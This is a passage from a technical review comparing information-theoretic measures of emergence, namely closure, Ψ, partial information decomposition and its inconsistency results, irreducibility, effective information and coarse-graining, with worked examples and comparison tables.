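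In all of these studies, the researchers chose V themselves, which Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. According to Riedl and Rosas, later work uses Ψ as a training objective, so that a learning algorithm finds the function that computes V. NIS+ does something similar for effective information. However, an algorithm that maximises Ψ would score the parity of two unconnected coins as highly as a parity that the system's own rules preserve.

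Riedl and Rosas also describe a test that does not need V. The analyst calculates each pair's synergy about its own joint future and takes the median across pairs. They acknowledge that this test detects only synergy between two elements. It would miss the parity-keeping system, where no pair of future bits is predictable.

### Closure: when the detail adds nothing

Closure compares V with the full state of the system rather than with its separate elements. Consider a system that cycles through four states, 0→1→2→3→0. An analyst who records only whether the state is even or odd can predict whether the next one will be even or odd, because the two alternate. Knowing the exact state would not improve that prediction, so this grouping is closed.

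Now suppose the analyst groups states 0 and 1 as A, and states 2 and 3 as B. From state 0 the system stays in A, and from state 1 it moves to B. This grouping fails because, if all four states are equally likely, the present group carries no information about the next group, while the exact state carries 1 bit.

Mathematicians have long studied this property as *lumpability*. A process is memoryless if its present state alone fixes the odds of each next state. A grouping is lumpable if the grouped process is memoryless too. To test for *strong* lumpability, the analyst checks that all states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. The even group passes because states 0 and 2 are both certain to move to an odd state, but group A fails because states 0 and 1 have different chances of moving to B. Under *weak* lumpability, the grouped process is memoryless only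 for particular starting distributions.

A grouping that fails this test can sometimes pass if its past values are also used. The cycle produces the sequence AABBAABB, so the last two groups identify the exact state. *Software in the natural world* defines closure using the macro variable's whole past, so the grouping into A and B is closed by that definition. But remembering two groups is no simpler than tracking the original states, because there are four possible combinations of groups and four states.

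If the cycle stalls one step in ten, remembering past groups no longer makes up for the information the A/B grouping discards. After the sequence B, A, A, the system could have moved on to state 1 or stalled in state 0, and the chance of moving to B next is 90% from state 1 and zero from state 0. The even/odd grouping is still closed, because every state has a 90% chance of switching group.

The closure test can also guide a search for macro variables. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) proposes measuring how much the detailed variables improve the prediction of a macro variable beyond what its own past provides. The analyst then looks for the macro variable that minimises this improvement. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth later developed the idea under the name *dynamical independence*, which holds when the improvement is zero.

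The 2010 paper also points out that several macro variables can be more independent of the detail together than individually. In the cycle, the A/B label is not independent if the analyst uses only its present value. The A/B and even/odd labels together identify the exact state, so the pair is independent.

### Prediction, control and computation

*Software in the natural world* compares closed macro variables to computer programs. A program that adds two numbers gives the same result regardless of what individual electrons in the chip are doing. The paper distinguishes three kinds of closure.

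*Informational closure*, the property described above, concerns prediction, while *causal closure* concerns control. To test for causal closure, the analyst sorts the system's detailed histories into classes called *causal states*, grouping histories that imply the same odds for the future of the macro variable V, and then sorts V's own histories in the same way. If the two sets of classes match one to one, every difference in the detail that changes the odds for V's future is also visible at the macro level. Someone who wants to control V can then set it without worrying about which detailed state produces it.

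The paper proves that informational closure (equal predictions) and causal closure (matching causal states) are equivalent, although the first may seem weaker. The result guarantees control only if the analyst has observed the whole system. If some variables are hidden, the causal states are only a best guess at the causes.

*Computational closure* is defined using the detailed system's causal states, which group its histories by what they predict about its detailed future. A macro variable is computationally closed if merging these states produces the macro variable's own causal states. Informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse is not true. A counterexample is a machine that displays one fair coin flip at each step and stores the next one inside. The display looks completely random, so it has a single causal state. The machine has two, one for each possible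 stored flip, and merging them gives the display's single state. The display is therefore computationally closed, but it is not informationally closed, because anyone who opens the machine can predict the next flip.

The paper's examples show how much detail a closed description can leave out. In a standard model of gas diffusion, molecules move between two connected chambers. Each step picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with a fixed probability. Forty molecules have about 1.1 trillion possible arrangements, but the number in the left chamber can take only 41 values. If ten are on the left, the chance of picking one of them is 10/40, whichever ten they are. A researcher can therefore simulate the count exactly without tracking individual molecules.

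The same applies to some models of refugee movements. Under certain conditions, the number of people in each camp is closed, so the computation needed for a simulation depends mainly on the number of camps, not the number of people.

A system can also have several closed levels. Suppose a walker moves at random around a network of 80 nodes, divided into two communities of ten and three of twenty. Links are much stronger within communities than between them, and their strength depends on nothing else. The walker's community is closed because the chance of moving to any given other community is the same from every node in the current one. The size of the walker's community is also closed. The analyst can therefore work with 80 nodes, five communities or two sizes, depending on the question.

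### Trivial closure

Closure alone is not enough to choose between such levels, and some variables are closed for uninteresting reasons. The complete detailed state is closed, and so is a constant. Liu and Zhang similarly point out that an analyst can always make levels consistent by merging every state into one. Pure noise is also closed, because nothing, including the detailed state, helps predict it.

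*Software in the natural world* deals with this by comparing causal states instead of variables. Noise and a constant each have a single causal state, so they count as the same trivial level. Two exact copies of a process also count as one level. The remaining closed levels form a hierarchy, from the full computation down to the trivial level. The paper treats this hierarchy as a blueprint of the system and does not name a best level. An analyst with a particular question could take the coarsest closed level that still answers it.

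Researchers also disagree about whether closure should be called "emergence". *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) calls every informationally closed coarse-graining an emergent level. *Emergence* (2025), a review of fields from physics to sociology, describes the relation between the three closures and emergence in the sense of novelty as unclear.

### Where the two tests disagree

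A macro variable can be emergent by the Ψ test without being closed. Suppose three bits keep their parity when the first bit is 0, but choose their next parity at random when it is 1. The current parity predicts the next one correctly three times out of four, which gives 0.189 bits of information. No single bit carries any information about the next parity, so Ψ is also 0.189. But knowing the first bit as well as the parity raises the information to 0.5 bits, because the first bit shows whether the parity will be kept or chosen at random.

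The table compares this case with the earlier ones using only the present values of V and the detailed state. The elements of the cycle are the two binary digits of the state's number.

| System and macro variable (values in bits) | V about V′ | Sum of elements about V′ | Ψ | Detailed state about V′ | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits that keep only their parity; the parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
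| The same with a shared persistent bit; the parity and that bit | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | Yes |
| Two coins left on a table; their parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Four-state cycle; even or odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Four-state cycle; {0,1} or {2,3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Parity that the first bit can disturb; the parity | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.5 | No |

The even/odd grouping is closed but not emergent, because it is the last binary digit of the state's number. An analyst can track that digit alone and needs no joint variable. The disturbed parity is emergent and worth tracking, because no single bit provides its information. But it is not closed, so an analyst who discards the bits loses accuracy.

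Closure is more useful for deciding how much detail to discard, but it is harder to test. The analyst has to estimate how well the complete detailed state predicts V′, and with 64 electrodes this requires the joint distribution that Ψ avoids. With limited data, a variable can also look closed only because the analyst has failed to find the detail that matters.

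## The first dispute: when do two parts carry the same information?

The closure test needs only ordinary mutual information, but irreducibility and synergy also depend on how the analyst defines redundancy or union information. The same system can have one bit of synergy under one definition and none under another.

### The same amount or the same content?

Williams and Beer's original measure, I_min, treats each outcome of the target separately. The information that an element X has about a particular outcome y is

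I(X;y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ (p(y|x) / p(y))

where the sum runs over the states of X. For each outcome, the analyst takes the smallest amount that any element has, then averages over the outcomes:

I_min = Σ p(y) min [I(X₁;y), I(X₂;y)]

The rationale is that every element has at least this much information about y, whatever else it has.

The minimum-mutual-information rule, or MMI, which Sas and colleagues used to correct Ψ, averages first and takes the minimum afterwards:

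redundancy = min [I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)]

Under MMI, the union information of several parts equals the information in the most informative part. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* proves that redundancy cannot exceed the MMI value if no piece of the decomposition is negative, so MMI gives the most synergy that the PID equations allow. MMI is also easy to calculate, which helps explain its use in studies of language models.

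A traffic light shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the light is equally likely to be red, amber or green. One sensor detects only red and the other only green. Each sensor carries 0.918 bits about the colour, and together they determine it fully, which takes 1.585 bits. MMI counts the full 0.918 bits as redundancy. I_min counts 0.585 bits, because when the light is red, the green sensor only rules out green, which raises the probability of red from 1/3 to 1/2. The synergy is 0.667 bits under MMI and 0.333 bits under I_min.

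Both rules have trouble with a target that copies two independent fair bits, as the corrected Ψ did with the two coins. They count 1 bit as redundant, although each element reveals a different bit, and so report 1 bit of synergy. Griffith and Koch call this result "palpably strange" because the two wires in the circuit never touch.

Malte Harder and colleagues made the same objection, that I_min counts equal amounts of information as the same information. They proposed an *identity property*, which says that if the target consists of the two elements, their redundancy should equal the mutual information between them. The redundancy of independent elements should then be zero.

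### Keeping each element's relation to the target

Griffith and Koch define union information directly. Someone who studies the elements one at a time can learn how each relates to the target, but not how the elements combine. Many imaginary systems fit that knowledge, and the union information is the information in the least informative of them:

I∪(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y) = min I*(X₁…Xₙ;Y), where p*(Xᵢ,Y) = p(Xᵢ,Y) for every i

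The asterisks mark quantities in the imaginary system. Any information the real system has above this minimum must come from how the elements combine. Griffith and Koch considered preserving only the amount of information in each element, but chose the stricter condition because it preserves the bits themselves.

In an AND gate, an input of 0 always gives an output of 0, and an input of 1 gives an output of 1 half the time. In a second system, the two inputs always match, and the output is 0 when both are 0 and a coin flip when both are 1. Each input has the same relation to the output as in the AND gate, but the second input adds nothing to the first, so the pair carries only 0.311 bits about the output. No system that preserves these relations can carry less, because one input alone already carries that much. The union information is therefore 0.311 bits, and whole-minus-union gives 0.811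 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy. Whole-minus-sum gives only 0.189 bits.

Griffith and Koch had no exact solution for their minimum, so they reported a range of 0.270 to 0.5 bits. Even that range implied that the two inputs have some redundancy even though they are independent, which early drafts of their paper had said was impossible. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. One comes from correlation between the elements, and the other arises because the elements relate to the target in similar ways. The AND gate has only the second kind.

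For the two-bit copy, the target determines both elements, so the only system that preserves each element's relation to the target is the real one. The union information is therefore 2 bits and the synergy is zero. The synergy is also zero for the traffic light, and for any other target that determines every element, for the same reason.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid the minimisation by always using the imaginary system in which each element keeps its relation to the target but the elements are independent of each other once the target is known. The redundancy is the mutual information between the elements in that system. For AND, the redundancy is 0.082 bits and the synergy is therefore 0.270 bits, the lowest value in Griffith and Koch's range. For the two-bit copy, both are zero.

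Lyu and colleagues prove that their formula satisfies every axiom on their list for two elements, but the list doesn't require synergy to be non-negative. If both elements hold the same copy of a fair bit, and that copy is wrong one time in ten, each element carries 0.531 bits about the original, and so does the pair. The imaginary system gives the two copies independent errors, which lowers the redundancy to 0.320 bits, and the synergy becomes 0.531 − 1.062 + 0.320 = −0.211 bits. This is a serious fault, because a second copy of an element should have no effect on synergy.

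### Comparing elements by their usefulness

Kolchinsky compares elements by how useful they are for making decisions. Suppose someone has to choose an action whose payoff depends on the target and can consult one element first. One element is more informative than another if it allows at least as high an expected payoff in every such problem. According to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, this is true exactly when adding noise to the more informative element can reproduce the other's relation to the target.

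Kolchinsky then borrows from set theory, where the union of several sets is the smallest set that contains them all. His union information is the information in the least informative variable that is still more informative than every element.

This gives the same number as Griffith and Koch's rule. Adding noise to such a variable can reproduce each element's relation to the target, and the reproductions together never have more information about the target than the variable did. They form one of the imaginary systems that Griffith and Koch allow. Conversely, the elements of such a system together are more informative than each one alone. The decision problem gives a practical reason for a rule that might otherwise look like a technical choice.

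| Rule (synergy in bits) | AND | Traffic light | Copy of two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole minus sum | 0.189 | −0.252 | 0 |
| I_min | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1 |
| MMI | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Griffith and Koch's minimum, and Kolchinsky's | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional independence (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the rules agree on AND because its two inputs relate to the output in exactly the same way. An analyst who tested software only on AND gates could miss the disagreement over the other two systems.

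### Three one-bit pieces in a two-bit whole

A full PID runs into contradictions with three or more elements, so choosing the rule that gives the most sensible answers for two does not settle the dispute. Johannes Rauh and colleagues published the standard example in 2014. X₁ and X₂ are fair bits, X₃ is their XOR, and the target consists of all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits of entropy.

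Each element carries 1 bit about the target, and any two elements are independent. The target is a relabelling of any two of them. For example, relabelling the values of X₁ and X₂ turns 00 into 000, 01 into 011, 10 into 101 and 11 into 110. If independent bits have no redundancy about a target that copies them, then no two of these elements can have any redundancy about this target.

The decomposition then has three pieces of 1 bit each. One is available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ jointly, and the other two follow the same pattern for X₂ and X₃. The three pieces add up to 3 bits, but the whole has only 2.

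*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* reduces the assumptions behind this contradiction to three: no piece may be negative, relabelling must not change any value, and two independent elements must have no redundancy about a target that consists of both. Any two of these assumptions are compatible, but all three cannot hold together with three or more elements. With only two elements, Griffith and Koch's rule satisfies all three.

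I_min avoids the contradiction because it does not satisfy the last assumption. It counts 1 bit as redundant among all three elements and the other bit as available from any pair. These add up to 2 bits, but only because I_min assigns redundancy to elements that reveal different bits of the target.

A measure called *shared exclusions* makes it easier to defend giving up that assumption. It defines redundancy as what two observers both know. In the two-bit copy, suppose both bits are 0, and one observer sees the first bit while the other sees the second. Both know that at least one bit is 0, which rules out the state 11. The probability of the true state rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the observers share log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. They share the same amount whatever the bits are. The measure gives this value without confusing amount with content, so the zero required by the identity property is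 not the only reasonable answer.

### The order of the target's components

Since the identity property is controversial, dropping it might seem the obvious solution. But *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* also proves that three more familiar properties clash, this time with only two elements. Ordinary mutual information has all three:

- *Non-negativity:* no piece is below zero.
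- *Invariance under relabelling:* renaming the states of a variable changes nothing.
- *The target chain rule:* redundancy about a target with two components is the redundancy about the first, plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

The proof uses two fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and a target that consists of X₁ and the XOR of both. We can apply the chain rule to the target's two components in either order.

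If we take X₁ first, the redundancy is zero because X₂ provides no information about X₁. Once X₁ is known, only X₂ can provide information about the XOR, so the redundancy is again zero and the total is 0 bits.

If we take the XOR first, the redundancy is zero, because neither element alone gives any information about it. Once the XOR is known, each element determines the other, so both fully determine the remaining component, X₁, and the redundancy is 1 bit. The total is now 1 bit, even though the target is the same and we have only changed the order of its components.

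Allowing negative pieces does not by itself remove the contradiction, because the proof uses only two consequences of non-negativity. The first is that an element with no information about the target has no redundancy with any other element. The second is that two elements that each determine the target share all the information about it.

Shared exclusions keeps the chain rule but gives up nonnegativity. If both inputs to a plain XOR gate are 0, the observers' shared knowledge again leaves three states, but only one gives the correct output. The probability of the correct output falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. A negative value makes sense here because the shared knowledge is misleading, but the measure is awkward to use when the goal is to find how much information the parts provide.

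The paper treats invariance under relabelling as the hardest property to give up, because someone's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether they use Celsius or Fahrenheit. Both I_min and Griffith and Koch's rule for two elements satisfy this property but not the chain rule, so an analyst who uses them cannot break a complicated target into components and add up the synergy in each.

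The loss matters in practice because recording more of the outcome can make an irreducible pair reducible. Under Griffith and Koch's rule, two fair bits have 1 bit of synergy about their XOR. If the analyst also records X₁ as part of the target, the synergy falls to zero, because the target is now a relabelling of the two bits.

### Changing how the pieces add up

Some researchers keep the pieces but add them up differently. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, argue that the sum in the three-bit example counts a single relation among the elements three times. They propose a new sum for targets with exactly three elements. In any such system, three of the pieces are each available either from one element or from the other two together. These three pieces have equal values, and the new sum leaves one of them out. The total for the example is then 3 − 1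 = 2 bits, as it should be.

They could not extend the repair to larger systems, and their later work suggests that no extension exists. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) compares two systems built from nine bits in three rows. Each row contains two fair bits and their XOR. X₁ holds the first bit of every row, X₂ the second and X₃ the third. The target takes X₁'s bit from the first row, X₂'s from the second and X₃'s from the third.

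In both systems, for each bit of the target, one element holds it and the other two together can reconstruct it. Both systems therefore decompose into the same three 1-bit pieces. In the first system the rows are independent, so the target has 3 bits of entropy. In the second, the rows are linked so that the target's third bit is the XOR of the other two, and the target has only 2 bits of entropy. Since the pieces are identical but the totals differ, no formula can calculate the total from the pieces alone.

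This result depends on Lyu and colleagues' choice to classify each bit of the target separately, according to which elements reveal it. In the second system these bits overlap, since any two determine the third. I_min would divide the information among the pieces differently, and they would add up to the correct total in both systems. The theorem therefore rules out only a PID that always places each bit of the target where an analyst would expect to find it. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding explicit relations between the pieces, for example with a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two items.

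In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu and colleagues define only unique information and synergy rather than the full list of pieces. They measure unique information by comparing one element with all the others jointly. In the three-bit example every element has zero unique information, which is right because the other two determine each one. They also tested their measures on the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of interacting spins. Synergy dominated after the phase transition when the target was the magnet's overall spatial order. For a local target, redundancy and unique information peaked near the transition and synergy was low.

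A more radical repair is to stop treating information as a set. Sets obey a distributive rule, so anything a set shares with the union of two others must also be shared with at least one of them. The three-bit example breaks this rule. The information X₁ and X₂ carry separately adds up to the whole target, so X₃'s bit lies inside their union, but X₃ has no redundancy with either. A non-distributive theory can accept this result.

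Kolchinsky drops a related rule called inclusion-exclusion, under which the size of the union of two sets is the sum of their sizes minus the size of their overlap. He defines redundancy independently of union information, as the information in the most informative variable that is less informative than every element.

Suppose two fair bits, X₁ and X₂, agree nine times out of ten, and the target consists of both. Each bit carries 1 bit of information about the target, and the union information is 1.469 bits, so inclusion-exclusion would give a redundancy of 0.531 bits. But a variable less informative than X₁ can depend on the target only through X₁, and one less informative than X₂ can depend on it only through X₂. Because every combination of the two bits sometimes occurs, only a variable independent of the target meets both conditions. Kolchinsky's redundancy is therefore zero.

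The unique information in each element is now 1 bit if the analyst subtracts the redundancy from the element's information, and 0.469 bits if the analyst subtracts the other element's information from the union. Kolchinsky accepts both as different kinds of unique information. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* objects that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information. If each element's unique information is 1 bit, the pieces of this 1.469-bit whole add up to 2 bits.

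### Do the four irreducibility measures survive?

Griffith and Harel's four measures, from IbE to IbAp, need only a measure of union information, not a full decomposition, so the contradictions over pieces that fail to add up may not affect them.

In the three-bit example, the target consists of the elements. Griffith and Koch prove that in this case their union information equals the elements' joint entropy, which is 2 bits. IbE is therefore 2 − 2 = 0, and the other three measures are also zero because none can exceed IbE. The calculation avoids the contradiction because it doesn't need to divide the 2 bits among the three elements.

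The contradiction returns if the analyst uses the same rule to calculate redundancy. Griffith and Koch do this by alternately adding and subtracting the union information of larger and larger groups. The three single elements carry 1 bit each, and each pair has 2 bits of union information, as do all three together. The redundancy among all three is therefore 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit, so the full decomposition is not sensible even though the union information is.

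The example is an easy test, because Griffith and Koch's rule gives zero synergy whenever the target determines every element. Stronger support comes from Griffith and Koch's proof that, for any number of parts, their union information meets the main conditions set by Griffith and Harel, including monotonicity. It is reasonable to infer that the inconsistency theorems do not rule out the four measures, although none of these papers proves this. The measures still lack a target chain rule, so the analyst has to choose the whole target before measuring.

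The conditions also allow more than one rule. MMI's union, the information in the best part, meets them all but can lead to a different granularity. In XorUnique, Griffith and Koch's rule gives the profile 1, 0, 0, 0, which separates the XOR pair from the letter. Under MMI, no part smaller than the whole recovers more than 1 of the 2 bits, so the profile is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the analyst would keep all three elements together.

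Griffith and Koch's rule is better than MMI for choosing a granularity, because the analyst will study all the parts and wants to know what they recover between them. MMI measures the information lost by keeping only the most informative part. That loss is still useful as an upper limit on irreducibility.

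## The second dispute: does irreducibility call for a coarser description?

Showing that three elements are irreducible does not by itself justify replacing them with a single macro variable. Griffith and Harel only group elements, and whether the analyst can also merge some of their states is a separate question. Varley and Hoel similarly distinguish "whole vs. parts" from "macro vs. micro" emergence. They accept that elements with joint effects may be good candidates for a macro description, but argue that joint effects alone do not show what a more detailed description would lose.

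Definitions of emergence differ on this point. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) instead requires a coarse-graining that compresses the description and still predicts. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) similarly requires a macro description that remains predictive without most of the detail. A system can carry synergistic information without having a coarse description that predicts well, and the reverse is also possible.

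### Synergy without a summary, and a summary without synergy

We can compare two functions of 20 fair bits. One is the parity of the bits. The other is a random function, where a coin flip sets the output for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each function's output has an entropy of about 1 bit, and no single input bit gives noticeable information about it.

Parity is easy to summarise in blocks. The first ten bits have 1,024 states, but only their parity affects the output, so the analyst can replace the block with one bit. The analyst can do the same for the other ten bits, and the XOR of the two summary bits is the parity of all twenty.

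With the random function, the analyst can merge two states of the first block without loss only if they give the same output for all 1,024 states of the second block. That is as unlikely as two series of 1,024 coin flips matching throughout, so the analyst almost certainly has to keep every state. Even merging the states in the best available pairs would lose nearly half the information.

| Function of 20 bits (irreducibility in bits) | IbE | IbDp | Ib2p | IbAp | States needed to summarise ten bits |
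|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random function | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 1,024 |

These values use Griffith and Koch's union information. Someone who lacks one input to the parity function knows nothing about the output. With the random function, the missing bit makes no difference half the time, so the other 19 bits carry about 0.5 bits of information about the output. Parity is more irreducible than the random function and also much easier to summarise.

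The random function does have a one-bit summary, which is its own output. But an analyst needs the full table of a million entries to compute it, so the summary makes nothing simpler.

The opposite case is the gas in two connected chambers. Suppose each molecule has the same chance of crossing at each step, independently of the others. A molecule's present position affects only its own next position, so studying the molecules separately loses nothing, and the irreducibility is zero. Yet the number of molecules in the left chamber is a closed macro variable. This summary works because the molecules are interchangeable, and it doesn't require them to interact.

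An analyst should therefore look for irreducible groups and closed summaries separately. Someone who looked for summaries only inside irreducible groups would miss the molecule count.

### Four tests on three systems

The table applies the main tests to three of the earlier examples. All states are equally likely at the start, and the target for irreducibility is the next state. The eight states of the chain are written as three bits, with 111 as the state that never changes, and the four-state cycle is written as a two-bit counter.

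| Test (values in bits) | Three bits that keep their parity | Eight-state chain | Four-state cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro variable V | Parity | Whether the state is 111 | Even or odd |
| Irreducibility: IbE, IbDp, Ib2p, IbAp | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.41, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Effective information, detailed and macro | 1 and 1 (tie) | 0.54 and 1 (macro higher) | 2 and 1 (detailed higher) |
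| Ψ(V) | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Is V closed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The probabilities of the chain's next state depend only on whether all three bits of its present state are 1. One bit carries 0.138 bits of information about this, two carry 0.294 and all three carry 0.544. Each bit has the same relation to the next state, so Griffith and Koch's union includes their information only once, and IbE is 0.544 − 0.138 = 0.406 bits. Splitting the system into a pair and a single bit leaves 0.544 − 0.294 = 0.25 bits irreducible, because the single bit adds nothing to the pair's information. Any other three-bit numbering of the states gives the same values.

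Irreducibility and effective information disagree because irreducibility compares the whole with its parts, while effective information compares it with a coarser version of itself. The parity-keeping bits are completely irreducible, but merging their states leaves effective information unchanged, because each parity covers four states. Hoel's newer score, CP, favours the parity description, since merging the states raises it from 0.33 to 1. For the counter, CP is 1 at both levels.

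IbE and Ψ both compare a whole with its elements, but they treat duplicated information differently. In the chain, Ψ subtracts the 0.138 bits three times and IbE subtracts them once, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.13 and 0.41.

Ψ can also conflict with effective information, because the inputs that give the macro description its advantage can make Ψ negative. To calculate the chain's macro value of 1 bit, the analyst puts the system into state 111 half the time. With those starting frequencies, V carries 1 bit about its own future, but each of the three elements carries 0.37 bits about V's future, so Ψ is 1 − 1.11 = −0.11.

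Closure does not distinguish between the three systems. The even/odd variable is closed even though it discards one of the counter's 2 bits, so the analyst must still decide whether a closed variable is worth predicting.

The conclusion about the counter also depends on the dispute over redundancy. Under the MMI rule, which Riedl and Rosas describe as a common choice, the counter's irreducibility would be 1 bit instead of zero. The values for the other two systems would stay the same.

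None of the tests accounts for how hard V is to compute. Suppose twenty bits change at random but always preserve the output of a random function that gives 0 and 1 equally often. The output is closed, its effective information is 1 bit at both levels, and its Ψ is almost exactly 1. These results are the same as for parity, although tracking this output requires the table of a million entries.

### Does coarse-graining turn redundancy into synergy?

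Varley and Hoel connect synergy and coarse-graining differently, arguing that a coarser description can convert redundant information into synergistic information, although it never increases the total. If so, reducing a system to its smallest units would lose synergistic information without reducing the total number of bits.

To test this, they use I_min to decompose the information that a network's past carries about its future. They arrange the PID pieces in layers, from information that every element holds at the bottom to information that requires all the elements at the top. The *synergy bias* is the average height of the information in these layers, on a scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

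An AND gate shows how the calculation works. Varley and Hoel count the gate itself as an element alongside its two inputs, and three elements have seven layers, numbered 0 to 6. The 0.311 bits that the inputs share are in layer 1, and the 0.5 bits that require both inputs are in layer 5. The synergy bias is therefore

(0.311 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 5/6) / 0.811 = 0.578

Varley and Hoel then compare each gate with a circuit of simpler gates that computes the same function. For example, an XOR can be built from a NAND (an AND with its output reversed), an AND and an OR.

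| Gate | Information, circuit | Information, single gate | Synergy bias, circuit | Synergy bias, single gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1.623 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.533 | 0.578 |
| OR | 2.811 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.518 | 0.578 |
| XOR | 2.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.52 | 0.833 |

The synergy bias rises in all three cases, but the total information falls. Varley and Hoel acknowledge that a sceptic could explain the rise without any conversion, because throwing away redundancy also increases synergy's share of the remaining information.

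Their second experiment keeps the total constant. They generated 200 random networks of three nodes and treated each as a macro description. They made a more detailed version by splitting one node into two equivalent nodes with the same inputs and outputs, and then splitting again. All 200 networks had a higher synergy bias at the macro level, and the difference was generally larger in networks that were more synergistic to begin with (a correlation of 0.82). Results were mixed for another 185 networks that were almost deterministic. Those with a macro bias below 0.5 typically became less synergistic when coarse-grained.

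This answers the sceptic's objection, but the way Varley and Hoel split the nodes may explain much of the result. The simplest such split is an exact copy. The XOR of two inputs has a synergy bias of 1. Adding a copy of X₁ makes the same bit available from X₂ together with either copy of X₁, which places the bit two layers below the top and lowers the bias to 0.67. Merging the copies raises the bias to 1 again. But an observer needs X₂ and one copy of X₁ in both descriptions, and IbE is 1 bit in both. The other three measures rise from 0 with the copy to 1 without it, but only because X₁X₂ is part of the larger system and all of the smaller one. The "conversion" in this example happens because the duplicate is no longer counted as a separate element.

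Coarse-graining can also remove synergy. In the example from Yang and colleagues, replacing two bits with their parity left a single variable that carried the information by itself. Merging the inputs to a joint calculation removes synergy in this way, whereas merging copies raises the synergy bias. Both may be sensible simplifications, so a rise or fall in synergy is a poor guide to whether a merge is worthwhile.

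### Is any level privileged?

Some biologists doubt that there is a best level. In 2012 the physiologist Denis Noble proposed "biological relativity", the theory that no level of causation is privileged. *The principles of systems biology* makes this the main principle of its eight, from which the others can be derived. *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* explains that causes run in both directions. Lower-level elements interact to produce changes at higher levels, and the higher levels constrain those interactions by setting many of their initial and boundary conditions.

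The three systems in the table give this view some support, because the verdicts depend on choices the analyst makes before measuring anything, such as what to count as a part. The irreducibility of the parity-keeping system falls from 1 bit to zero if the analyst counts the parity itself as a part.

Irreducibility also depends on the target. The counter's irreducibility is zero when the target is its complete next state, but 1 bit when the target is only the high bit's next value, because that value is the XOR of the counter's two present bits.

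Changing the timescale can reverse that result. Over two steps, the high bit always flips and the low bit stays the same, so each bit can be predicted from its own present value and the interaction disappears. The grouping of states 0 and 1 against states 2 and 3 is closed over two steps, although it was not closed over one step using present values alone. The starting distribution also matters because it determined whether Ψ was positive or negative for the chain.

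Liu and Zhang reach a similar conclusion for coarse-graining in general. They define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen coarse-graining, and argue that the best view of a system depends on that property. In one of their examples, reducing a polygon from 81 corners to 9 improves one measure of symmetry and worsens another. But they deny that this makes emergence subjective. Once the analyst has fixed the property, the coarse-graining and the rules for an acceptable merge, these determine whether there is emergence.

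Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, object that treating all levels as equal cannot explain why some descriptions capture a system's workings much better than others. Merging random parts of a computer's transistors, for instance, would produce obscure variables with confusing relationships. In one example, a six-state system has a CP of 0.63. Grouping its states into suitable pairs raises the CP to 0.84, while a different grouping into the same number of states lowers it to 0.13.

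Jansma and Hoel propose keeping a small set of levels instead of a single best one. The analyst calculates CP for every possible grouping of the states and keeps a grouping only if its CP is higher than that of every finer grouping that could be merged to produce it. They apply this to a system with one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states. Only five of its 52 possible descriptions add anything, and the largest gain comes from the one that separates source, cycle and sinks.

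This is a good reply to the claim that all levels are equally informative, but the analyst still has to accept the detailed states, the time step, the CP formula and a uniform distribution at each level. Noble's principle rules out privileging a level *a priori* (before any investigation), so it is compatible with later finding that a few levels answer a particular question best.

### Trading detail against the cost of description

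Another approach treats choosing the right level as a trade-off between how much a description covers and how long it is. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam developed the *complexity profile* to show how much information a system has at each scale, where scale is the number of elements that act together. In a market panic, for example, many investors sell at once, so a short description covers a lot of behaviour.

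Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, define the profile C(k) as the total information that involves at least k elements. C(1) is the entropy of the whole system. There is no separate target, because the aim is to describe the elements themselves.

They also introduce the *marginal utility of information*, which measures what each additional bit of description is worth. The utility of a description d is the total information it carries about the elements, counted separately for each one:

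utility = I(d;X₁) + … + I(d;Xₙ)

Allen and colleagues find the highest utility that any description of a given length can achieve. The marginal utility is the increase in this maximum for each extra bit of length.

| Three fair bits | C(1), C(2), C(3) | Marginal utility |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3, 0, 0 | 1 for each of three bits |
| Two copies and one independent bit | 2, 1, 0 | 2 for the first bit, 1 for the second |
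| Three copies | 1, 1, 1 | 3 for one bit |
| Each bit is the XOR of the other two | 2, 2, −1 | 1.5 for each of two bits |

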